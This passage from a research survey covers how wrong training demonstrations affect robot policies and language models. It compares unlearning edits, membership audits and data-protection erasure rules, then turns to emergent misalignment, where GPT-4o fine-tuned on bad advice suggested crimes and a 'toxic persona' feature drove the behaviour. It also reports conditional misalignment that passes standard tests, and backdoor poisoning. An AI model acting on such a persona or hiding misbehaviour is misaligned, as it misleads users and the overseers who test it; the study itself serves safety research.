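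However, a model that retains good behaviour may also retain bad behaviour. The same experiments suggest that retention depends on whether training still includes the old data. When π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained on each new task without any earlier data, its success on earlier tasks in one benchmark fell by 70 points on average. Clean fine-tuning also leaves out the bad demonstrations, so a pretrained model might lose the wrong behaviour with enough training. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark tasks had different instructions, whereas the right and wrong cup releases share the same one.

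Another difference is that Li and colleagues trained π0.5 with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. According to *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), LoRA preserves more of what a model learned in pretraining than full fine-tuning does. If the wrong release depends mostly on the adapters, relatively few updates might be enough to correct it. But training only the adapters limits how far an edit can change the policy, so LoRA could make the correction easier or harder.

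No experiment has isolated any of these causes. The October runs come closest because they varied the amount of training for π0.5, but they did not include a long ACT run. A fuller test would fine-tune both policies for several lengths of time and repeat the π0.5 runs without pretraining and without adapters.

### What 20 attempts can establish

The main weakness of the cup trials is that Li and colleagues finished testing one version before starting the next. If a camera shifted or the gripper wore down during the day, the effect would look like a difference between versions, even with matched cup positions. An earlier session can't serve as a check because a fault in recording its outcomes made it unusable.

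*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes the field's reference protocol, which avoids the problem by alternating between policies within a session without telling the operator which one is running. The protocol also includes written success criteria, independent scoring and matched starting conditions. The same survey cites one team's standard of 50 real attempts per policy and condition, but 20 is normal for the field. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual range at 10 to 60 and notes that papers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

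Small samples matter most when success rates are close. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 attempts per policy. The cup trials had too few attempts to rank redirection against the August fine-tuning of π0.5, or to show how close either comes to a clean retrain. The drop in success after contamination is much too large to be sampling error. Equipment drift is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to cut successes from 20 to 5 for ACT and from 19 to 2 for π0.5, and to produce the same kind of failure nearly every time.

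Measurements on recorded data can't replace the missing attempts. Held-out loss predicted success poorly in simulation, and *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that both loss and action error also predicted it poorly in 930 attempts with four types of policy on a low-cost arm.

Li and colleagues have published a plan for a stronger cup experiment, which they had not yet run when they reported these results. It would test the clean retrain, the contaminated policy, redirection and gradient ascent in random order over several sessions. Two blinded scorers would score the attempts, and there would be enough attempts to detect a difference of a size fixed in advance. The plan does not include clean fine-tuning.

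## Audits of what an edit removed

After redirection, ACT delivered the cup in 18 of 20 attempts. It also still predicted the 30 bad demonstrations far better than a policy that had never trained on them. Whether that matters depends on why someone wanted the demonstrations gone. An edit can have three aims:

- Stop the wrong behaviour, so that the robot no longer releases the cup at the displaced point and does everything else as well as before.
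- Match a clean retrain, so that the policy acts as it would have acted without those demonstrations, even if that makes it worse at the task.
- Leave no detectable trace, so that nobody who examines the policy can tell that it trained on them.

A safety fix must stop the wrong behaviour, including in situations that nobody tested. It doesn't matter for safety if an auditor can still recognise the old training data. When a person withdraws consent, their demonstrations may have been good, so the audit has to check whether the policy still depends on the recordings or reveals them. Task success is a poor measure of either.

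### What data-protection guidance asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent at any time and, in certain cases, have their data erased. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from France's data-protection authority, CNIL, applies these rights to training data and to the trained model unless it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in an opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each case separately.

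CNIL regards retraining without the data as the most effective response to a removal request. Developers can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. They can also refuse if retraining would be disproportionate, as when a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model. In that case, CNIL recommends filtering the model's output. Filters suit a chatbot better than a robot arm, whose output is a stream of joint positions. It is also harder to argue that retraining is disproportionate for a policy like π0.5 on the cup data, which takes about 15 hours to train.

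Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, describe a dispute over whether people can demand full retraining. Some legal scholars argue that they can, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. Edits that need less computation than retraining may leave residual effects, and there is no standard way to verify them. They can also create a new privacy risk, because someone who can query the model before and after an edit may be able to infer the deleted data from the difference. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) says that unlearning could replace retraining or output filters, but only if it can guarantee the deletion of specific data. None of the edits to the cup policies offers such a guarantee.

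Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is personal if it relates to someone whom a person could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. One example is taxi location data, which a company collects to plan routes but which also shows when drivers take breaks. Demonstrations stored under an operator's name would probably qualify too, even though they record a robot arm, because they could show how well that operator works.

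The trade news site PPC Land reports that, under the same draft, being able to tell that someone's data was in a training set can by itself breach one of the criteria for anonymity. A breach leads to further analysis rather than a final conclusion, because the chance of identification has to be insignificant but doesn't have to be zero. Membership tests are therefore relevant to a withdrawal of consent, and CNIL lists them among the ways to check what a model has learned about a person. But Li and colleagues say of their own audits that passing one isn't the same as complying with the law.

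### Distance to a clean retrain

Li and colleagues audit behaviour by running an edited policy and a clean retrain on the same recorded observations and measuring how far apart their actions are. Even retrains that differ only in their random seed produce different actions, so the researchers use the average distance between three clean retrains as a floor. An edited policy at this floor is as close to a clean retrain as the retrains are to each other.

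The table gives these distances for ACT in raw joint units, using observations from the 30 bad demonstrations. The distances cover the 25 actions the robot carries out before the policy predicts again.

| Version of ACT | Before the branch point (47% of frames) | At the branch point (9%) | Just after it (8%) | Rest of the recording (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between clean retrains (the floor) | 2.83 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 7.27 |
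| Contaminated | 4.48 | 3.99 | 13.25 | 16.51 |
| Redirection, 200 steps | 4.10 | 3.45 | 7.21 | 15.90 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 200 steps | 4.31 | 3.92 | 12.23 | 16.12 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 5.70 | 5.25 | 15.84 | 23.44 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 11.56 | 7.97 | 18.68 | 30.15 |

At the branch point, the contaminated policy was 2.18 units above the floor, and redirection closed 24.9% of that gap. Doubling the number of redirection steps didn't help. Gradient ascent moved the policy away from the retrain, widening the gap by 58% after 200 steps and by 182% after 400.

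Clean fine-tuning closed almost none of the gap. The figure is 3.4% in one of the paper's tables and 1.6% in its main text. The smaller figure appears to cover all 50 actions that ACT predicts from each observation.

The choice matters much more for redirection, which closed 75.1% of the gap over all 50 actions. The contaminated policy's plans go furthest wrong near the end, where redirection corrected them most. It closed about 83% of the gap in the second half of each plan (calculated by subtraction), but the robot discards that half, so 24.9% is the fairer figure. In the paper's check on three training runs, redirected policies were within 5% of the retrain level at the branch point, which is hard to reconcile with a distance almost twice the floor.

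The other columns may partly explain how a policy can close a quarter of the gap and still succeed 18 times out of 20. Just after the branch point, redirection closed 54% of the gap, but in the rest of the recording it closed only 7%. The arm reaches the scenes in those later observations only after taking the wrong path, so a robot that turns the right way never encounters them. If a knock pushed the arm onto the wrong path, the edited policy would probably still follow that path to the displaced release. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the repair doesn't extend to such states. For a safety fix, this limitation is more serious than anything the membership test can show.

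### Testing for membership

A policy usually predicts demonstrations from its training set better than new ones. Li and colleagues averaged the policy's loss over 64 frames in each of the 30 bad demonstrations and each of 10 matched recordings that were not in the training set.

The AUC, which Bedi used to score the detection of defects, is here the probability that a randomly chosen training demonstration has a lower loss than a randomly chosen outside recording, counting ties as half. For the contaminated ACT policy, the training demonstration had the lower loss in all 300 pairs, so the AUC was 1.000.

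Guessing would give 0.5, but the clean retrains averaged 0.639 even though they had trained on none of the 40 recordings. With groups this small, one group can easily contain recordings that are easier to predict, just by chance. Random regroupings of the recordings gave anything from 0.24 to 0.76. The right comparison for an edited policy is therefore 0.639, and Li and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.105 as noise.

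In *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion*, Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2022) give an example of what happens without this comparison. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then retrained it without the sevens that have a crossbar. A membership attack still labelled all the removed sevens as training data, probably because the retrained classifier was confident about them anyway. Judged by that attack alone, even complete retraining would have seemed not to delete them.

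### What a ranking misses

The AUC depends only on the order of the losses, so it would stay the same if an edit made every loss ten times as large. It may therefore fail to detect what Li and colleagues call overshoot, where an edit damages a policy's predictions so much that the policy fits the removed demonstrations much worse than a clean retrain does.

An audit can compare the edited policy with clean retrains, which are policies trained without the removed demonstrations. It divides the edited policy's loss on those demonstrations by the retrains' loss on them. A ratio below 1 means the edited policy still fits the demonstrations better than the retrains do. A ratio above 1 means the edit overshot, so the policy fits them worse than if it had never been trained on them.

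| Version of ACT | AUC | Loss relative to clean retrains |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retrains | 0.639 | 1 |
| Contaminated | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Clean fine-tuning, 200 steps | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirection, 200 steps | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 100 steps | 0.940 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 300 steps | 0.557 | 1.59 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 0.533 | 1.83 |

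The loss rose from 16% below the level of the retrained policies after 200 steps of gradient ascent to 59% above it after 300. Both versions have an AUC within 0.105 of the retrained policies' AUC, so both would pass a test based on ranking. An auditor who also looked for unusually high losses would notice that the 300-step policy had been edited, but this wouldn't prove that any memory of the demonstrations remained.

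Yoon and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to hide the crossed sevens. They trained a classifier to respond to crossed sevens as an untrained network would, and the success rate of the membership attack fell from 100% to zero. But they still produced unusually weak signals in the next-to-last layer, so anyone who could look inside the network could pick them out.

### Why redirection leaves a trace

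Redirection changed what the policy does at the branch point, a small part of each bad demonstration. The policy's loss there, relative to the retrains, rose from 0.26 to 1.07, about the level of a policy that never saw the demonstrations. In the last part of the recordings, the loss rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The membership test averages over the whole demonstration, so the many frames where the loss barely changed largely determine the result.

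A second test compared each demonstration's loss with the losses of five retrained policies on the same demonstration. It also flagged all 30 demonstrations in the redirected policy. Running the same edit for longer is unlikely to remove the trace, since the AUC was still 0.990 after 400 steps.

Clean fine-tuning slightly improved the policy's fit to the demonstrations it was supposed to forget, from 0.22 to 0.19. Good and bad demonstrations share the reach and the lift, so training on the good ones may help the policy predict both.

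### Gradient ascent depends on the training run

Li and colleagues repeated the edits on two more contaminated ACT policies, trained the same way but with different random seeds. The results of gradient ascent varied more between policies, while redirection gave nearly the same result each time, with an AUC of 1.000 and a relative loss of about 0.4.

| Gradient ascent on ACT | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
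|---|---|---|---|
| AUC after the full edit | 0.533 | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| Relative loss after the full edit | 1.83 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| Change in the action gap after 300 steps | 128% wider | 63% narrower | 27% narrower |

(The action gaps are at the branch point and cover all 50 predicted actions.)

Relative loss isn't enough by itself either. In Run 2, the average loss was close to the retrain level, yet the removed demonstrations still had lower losses than the outside recordings in 91% of pairs.

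Li and colleagues trace the variation to the target loss that limits the edit. The target settled at 0.547, 0.362 and 0.413 in the three runs, while the clean retrains' loss was 0.461. They write that the edit overshoots exactly when the target exceeds the retrain level. That fits the first two runs, but the third ended 19% above the retrain level even though its target was below it. In any case, a team couldn't use experience with one training run to choose a safe number of steps for another in advance.

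### Other policies and tasks

On the cup task, every edited version of π0.5 had an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.558 for its clean retrains. The relative loss rose from 0.10 in the contaminated policy to 0.34 after redirection or fine-tuning and 0.44 after gradient ascent.

The fine-tuned π0.5 policy regained nearly all its lost success on the robot, but its actions on the recorded observations moved only 4.6% of the way to those of a clean retrain. These results are compatible because the audit uses scenes from bad demonstrations, while the robot's success depends on scenes the policy reaches by itself. A small correction in aim could also be enough to stop the cup from toppling.

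A diffusion policy trained on the cup data had an AUC of 0.780 before editing. After 500 steps of gradient ascent, its AUC was 0.560, close to the 0.534 of its clean retrains, and its relative loss was 1.52. An edit of 200 steps considerably raised the loss on the bad demonstrations but did not measurably change the policy's actions. A policy's loss on the removed demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to its actions.

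On mirrored Push-T, all the reflected demonstrations were in the training set, so Li and colleagues made outside recordings by reflecting other good demonstrations. Five clean retrains averaged an AUC of 0.534, close to the chance level of 0.5, which suggests that these recordings were a fair comparison. The contaminated policies scored between 0.981 and 0.997 and fitted the reflected demonstrations about ten times as well as the retrains did. Fine-tuning and the weaker gradient ascent changed the AUC by at most 0.003. Even the stronger ascent, which recovered about half of the lost success by damaging the policy, left the AUC between 0.964 and 0.985.

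The opposite failure occurred on robomimic's can task. EU-k, which retrains only the last layers of a network, had the best membership score of the 14 methods compared, with an AUC within 0.008 of the clean retrains', but the resulting policy could no longer do the task at all. SCRUB came within 0.025 and also ruined the policy. A network that has learned nothing would probably pass the membership test too, because it predicts all demonstrations equally badly.

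### A joint test with 19 retrains

An edited policy matches a clean retrain only if it passes both audits at once. Li and colleagues combined them into a single test for ACT on the cup data, using 19 clean retrains that differed only in their random seed. The test works as follows:

1. For each policy, take three numbers: its action distance to the retrains at the branch point, how far its relative loss is from 1 in either direction, and how far its AUC is from 0.639 in either direction.
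2. Express each number in units of its normal variation among the retrains.
3. Score the policy by whichever of the three is most unusual.
4. Score each retrain in the same way against the other 18.
5. Count how many retrains score at least as high as the edited policy, add one, and divide by 20. The result is *p*.

If an edited policy were indistinguishable from a clean retrain, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 19 retrains, so it would have a 5% chance of ranking as the most unusual. All nine versions of ACT in the test, including the unedited contaminated policy, scored higher than every retrain, so each had *p* = 0.05.

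This is the lowest value a test with 19 retrains can give, so it can't show how badly a version failed. The scores are more informative. The retrains scored between 0.4 and 3.3, while redirected ACT scored 16 to 18, the contaminated policy 31, fine-tuned ACT 33, and the two longest gradient ascents 57. After 200 steps of ascent, both membership numbers were close to the retrains', but the policy still scored 32 because of its actions.

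The test can reject a claim of deletion but can't prove one, because a high *p* would mean only that these three measurements showed nothing unusual. It also requires 19 retrains, and a team that can do even one could use the retrained policy instead of the edited one. The test is useful for judging editing methods in research, but much less so for handling an individual request.

### Erasing and correcting

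Even a perfect match to a model retrained without the bad data doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In another experiment, Yoon and colleagues labelled every crossed seven in the training data as a two. The classifier then misclassified every crossed seven in the test set. Retraining without the mislabelled images raised accuracy on crossed sevens to 74.5%, and with the correct labels to 100%. Using only the information that these images were not twos also raised it to 100%.

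Deleting a wrong answer from the training data does not supply the right one. The retrained classifier's predictions for the removed images had to rely on what it had learned from other digits, and in related tests such predictions sometimes changed from one pass through the training data to the next.

In the cup data, the 100 good demonstrations contain the right actions, which is why the clean retrain worked on the robot, but this may not be so everywhere. In the earlier table-corner example, 20 of the 26 demonstrations were bad, and deleting them leaves only six there. If all 26 had been bad, a clean retrain would have no example of a delivery from that corner. Collecting new good demonstrations would then be a better safety fix than deletion. Redirection couldn't replace the new demonstrations, because it takes its right actions from existing good ones.

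### When only some bad demonstrations are known

Someone repairing a robot may have found only part of the bad data, whereas a person who withdraws consent can usually be matched to a list of recordings. A model retrained on everything else then still learns from the bad data that was missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) call repairing a model under these conditions corrective unlearning. Retraining is no longer the gold standard in this case, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also points out.

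Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of bad data on image classifiers. For the poisoning test, they added a small patch of white pixels to 1% of the training images and gave those images the same class label, which created a backdoor. For the confusion test, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then ran each repair method with between 10% and 100% of the altered images identified.

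Retraining without the known poisoned images made no difference until at least 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. A little over 100 poisoned images in a dataset of 50,000 were enough to keep the backdoor working. When labels had been swapped instead, retraining helped steadily more as a larger share of the mislabeled images was identified.

One likely reason for the difference is that no clean image contains the white patch, so nothing in the remaining data contradicts the poisoned examples, whereas correctly labelled cats and dogs contradict the swapped labels. The cup data should behave more like the confusion test, since good demonstrations pass through the same branch point. If a team found and removed 15 of the 30 bad demonstrations, the share of bad demonstrations would fall from 23% to 13%. But removing half of the 20 bad demonstrations in the table corner would leave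 ten bad ones and six good ones, and a policy that follows the majority would still fail there every time.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the other data. It removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. It did nothing against swapped labels, probably because their effect was spread over many weights, and it lowered accuracy on unrelated images by 3 to 9 percentage points after poisoning. SSD also ruined the policy in Li and colleagues' comparison on robomimic, where all the bad demonstrations were known.

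SCRUB pushes a model away from its original answers on the known bad data. It performed considerably better when Goel and colleagues tried it on medical images with only two possible labels, where moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one. For a robot arm, moving away from one wrong action can lead to another, because there are many wrong actions.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) proposes a repair that needs neither the original training data nor the actual corrupted examples. The method treats training on partly corrupted data as learning a clean task and a corrupt task at once, and tries to subtract the corrupt task from the model's weights. This would suit a team that has inherited a policy without its dataset. However, a related subtraction method was among those that ruined the robomimic policy, and it left the AUC further from that of the clean retrains than redirection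 did.

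## Sequence models trained on partly wrong examples

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning on text, and its training objective doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either.

A language model can't output the average of two words the way a robot can release a cup halfway between two points. It has to select one word, and the temperature setting determines how. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each word with the probability it learned in training. Near 0, it almost always selects the most probable word.

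### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in written records of online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500 when the temperature was 0.001. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

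Lowering a model's temperature helps when players make different mistakes, but not when most of them make the same one. Suppose ten players face the same position, and four of them find the best move. If the other six each make a different mistake, the best move is still the most common. A model that copies the frequencies plays it 40% of the time, as the players did, while a model that always takes the most likely move plays it every time. But if the six all make the same mistake, that mistake is the most common move, and lowering the temperature to zero makes the model play it every time.

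The paper proves that a model matching the frequencies of equally weighted players can never outscore the best of them, but that at a low temperature it can outscore a player whose errors are uniformly random. This improvement requires the errors to be uncorrelated, which agrees with the noisy-teacher theory described earlier.

The benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few decisions. Reducing it from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some.

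Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 did vary less in their choice of move than weaker groups. This fits the explanation, but it could also mean that more of them found the good move. The researchers did not measure how often the players who erred made the same mistake.

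### Shared misconceptions

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the voting argument on invented facts. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen wrong belief about each of the others. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 100 such experts' answers was right on more than 80% of questions when it chose its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

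On a typical fact, about 20 experts are right and 80 are wrong, but the 80 give many different answers. If just 21 of them gave the same wrong answer, it would replace the correct answer as the most common one.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, but argue that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because the right answers then dominate each subject. In the earlier table-corner example, by contrast, the operator who had misunderstood the task supplied most of the recordings. The experiment on specialists only partly supports the paper's argument, because the experts' wrong beliefs were still random replacements.

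### Random errors against one false rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of random errors with consistent ones in text. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset, while in the other a single false rule produced every wrong solution to a given type of problem.

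A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would assign the correct solution half the probability. With 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors assigned it 59.0%, counting every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. When the errors followed the false rule, models of the same size assigned it 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions compared were equally long. The gap was wider when the models wrote their own solutions, always taking the most likely next character. Of these solutions, 52.8% were correct after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

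When the wrong solutions followed one rule, the model favored them more often as their share of the training data grew. With 60% wrong, it rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of cases, and with 80% wrong, in 90%. When the errors were random and outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model still assigned the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, above the 20% expected if it had reproduced the training proportions.

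A wrong mode can also include several errors. In another dataset, one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so the model could learn to predict it. The correct solution's share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random and the model was the same size. This matches the definition used for robots, where errors count as noise only if they average to zero at each observation. The lower share could also mean the model was less sure of its arithmetic. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error used in training.

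Krestnikov first thought that models favour correct solutions because they are easier to compress, but withdrew the supporting experiments when better measurements contradicted them. In one unexplained exception, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem lost some probability to the correct solution.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes small models that learned to add increasingly long numbers, partly by training on their own answers. The models coped when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the answers to the newest, longest sums. They also had many correct shorter sums to learn from, which helps explain this tolerance. Their own mistakes, such as a dropped digit or a digit off by one, did more harm than random answers of comparable accuracy.

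### Fine-tuning a model that already knows better

The models above were trained from scratch. Pretraining data usually contains the right answer many times, so a minority of wrong examples may do less damage when a pretrained model is fine-tuned. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports results for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a dataset in which 25% of the worked solutions were completely flawed. The model did about as well on mathematics problems as it did after training on human-written solutions, but 5 percentage points worse than after training on correct solutions written by a larger model. The flaws included invented formulas, which probably varied from problem to problem.

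In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong examples more widely. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time from four fields and tested it at temperature 0. The table gives the number of poor or dangerous answers to about 100 questions when the wrong training examples were obviously wrong.

| Share of examples wrong | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
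|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

Only about a tenth of the model's answers were bad at 50% contamination, whereas half would have been if it had reproduced the mix in its training data. Choosing the most likely word at each step should favour whichever kind of answer is more common, and when the two are equally common, pretraining probably favours the right one. Robot policies, by contrast, usually failed at least in proportion to their bad demonstrations.

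These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave four bad answers on code and none in the other fields. Excellent answers did become rarer, falling from 92 to 42 in health when 10% of the examples were wrong. But the researchers did not fine-tune a model on correct examples alone, so fine-tuning itself may have caused that drop.

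### When wrong training spreads

Training a language model on wrong answers in one narrow area can also change how it behaves in other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, suggested crimes when asked for ways to make money.

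The team then mixed right and wrong examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test with their own models.

| Study | Wrong examples | Lowest share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial advice | 75% |
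| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong code | None, even at 90% |

These thresholds vary between experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured misalignment rates depend on the data, the model and the training setup, and that two models with the same rate may misbehave in quite different ways. Small rates also need to be compared with a baseline. *Position* (2026) found that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on preferences that were not malicious. Ouyang and colleagues' rate of 5.0% for subtly wrong financial advice at 75% contamination falls within that range, although the two studies used different tests.

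Adding good data from another field may not help much. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing ordinary conversations into training data of bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, if at all.

The leading explanation is that the model already contains the bad behaviour, because it learns during pretraining to write like the many villains and cynics in internet text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into distinct features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Playing such a character makes wrong advice more probable, so training on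 wrong advice strengthens the character and, with it, the character's other behaviour.

The feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were wrong, although the behavioural tests still detected nothing at that level. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

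### How much clean fine-tuning restored

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

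The misaligned answers are a side effect of training on insecure code. It is therefore misleading to compare how easily they were removed with the 1,000 updates of clean fine-tuning that π0.5 needed to recover most of its lost success on the cup task. The insecure code itself is the counterpart of the robot's displaced cup release. The model that trained on health advice stopped giving misaligned answers but still wrote more insecure code than the one that trained on secure code. Clean examples from another field can apparently suppress the side effect without correcting the insecure coding.

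In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models can pass standard tests after training on 10,000 clean examples, or despite a high share of bad examples in their training data, and still sometimes misbehave in contexts that resemble the bad data. A good score on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has been repaired. The OpenAI researchers also caution that light fine-tuning may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

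### What does not carry over from robots

Bad demonstrations usually do a robot less harm when they are scattered, because they don't form a local majority. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found the opposite for the spread of misalignment in a single model, where a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when it covered more topics. A likely reason is that wrong answers on many subjects have little in common except the kind of character who would give them.

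In the same paper, no edit to the weights after training removed the misaligned disposition. Redirection had an easier target in the cup policies because they had a branch point, which a change of character lacks.

The robot trials also can't show whether the error spreads beyond the demonstrated task, because they tested each policy only on that task. A policy like ACT, trained from scratch on one task, has learned nothing else that the error could affect. But vision-language-action models start from networks trained on web text and images, so the error could spread in them.

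### Deleting examples by their estimated influence

One way to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model is to find the training examples that caused it, delete them and retrain. Methods for finding these examples are called training-data attribution, and they include the influence functions that researchers have used to filter robot demonstrations. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tested whether deleting the examples and retraining removes the behaviour.

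Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 25,000 varied examples and picked seven behaviours that appeared afterwards. These included using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They used several attribution methods to rank the examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

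For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less. Removing all bold type from the training data did not change how often the model used bold. Refusal was the exception, since removing the top-ranked examples reduced it and adding such examples to a dataset of coding problems brought it back.

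A second test showed that the methods had some use. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones. Each method then removed 6,000 examples. The table also gives the share of risky advice among the remaining examples, calculated from their counts.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky advice in the remaining data | Misaligned answers |
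|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 29% | 12.15% |
| Change in internal activity | 32% | 6.14% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 24% | 2.65% |
| Another language model reads each example | 3% | 0% |
| Known source labels | 0% | 0% |

Simply reading the examples worked best. Influence functions left slightly less of the risky advice in the training data than the method based on changes in activity, but the resulting model gave about twice as many misaligned answers. Which bad examples remain may therefore matter as well as how many, although chance differences between training runs could also explain the result.

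Rosser and Lee think that most of the seven behaviours existed in the model before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character. Training on coding problems alone brought out all of them except refusal, some more weakly than others. If almost any fine-tuning data can bring out a behaviour, no small group of examples is responsible for it, so deleting such a group won't remove it.

Deleting examples and retraining can therefore work only if those examples taught the behaviour. Otherwise, retraining from the same pretrained model will bring it back, however good the filter. Before building a filter, a team can check this by fine-tuning the model on a small, unrelated part of the data and seeing whether the behaviour still appears. The cup data doesn't need this check. Policies retrained on clean demonstrations almost always succeeded, so the displaced release came from the bad demonstrations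 and not from anything the policies had learned before.
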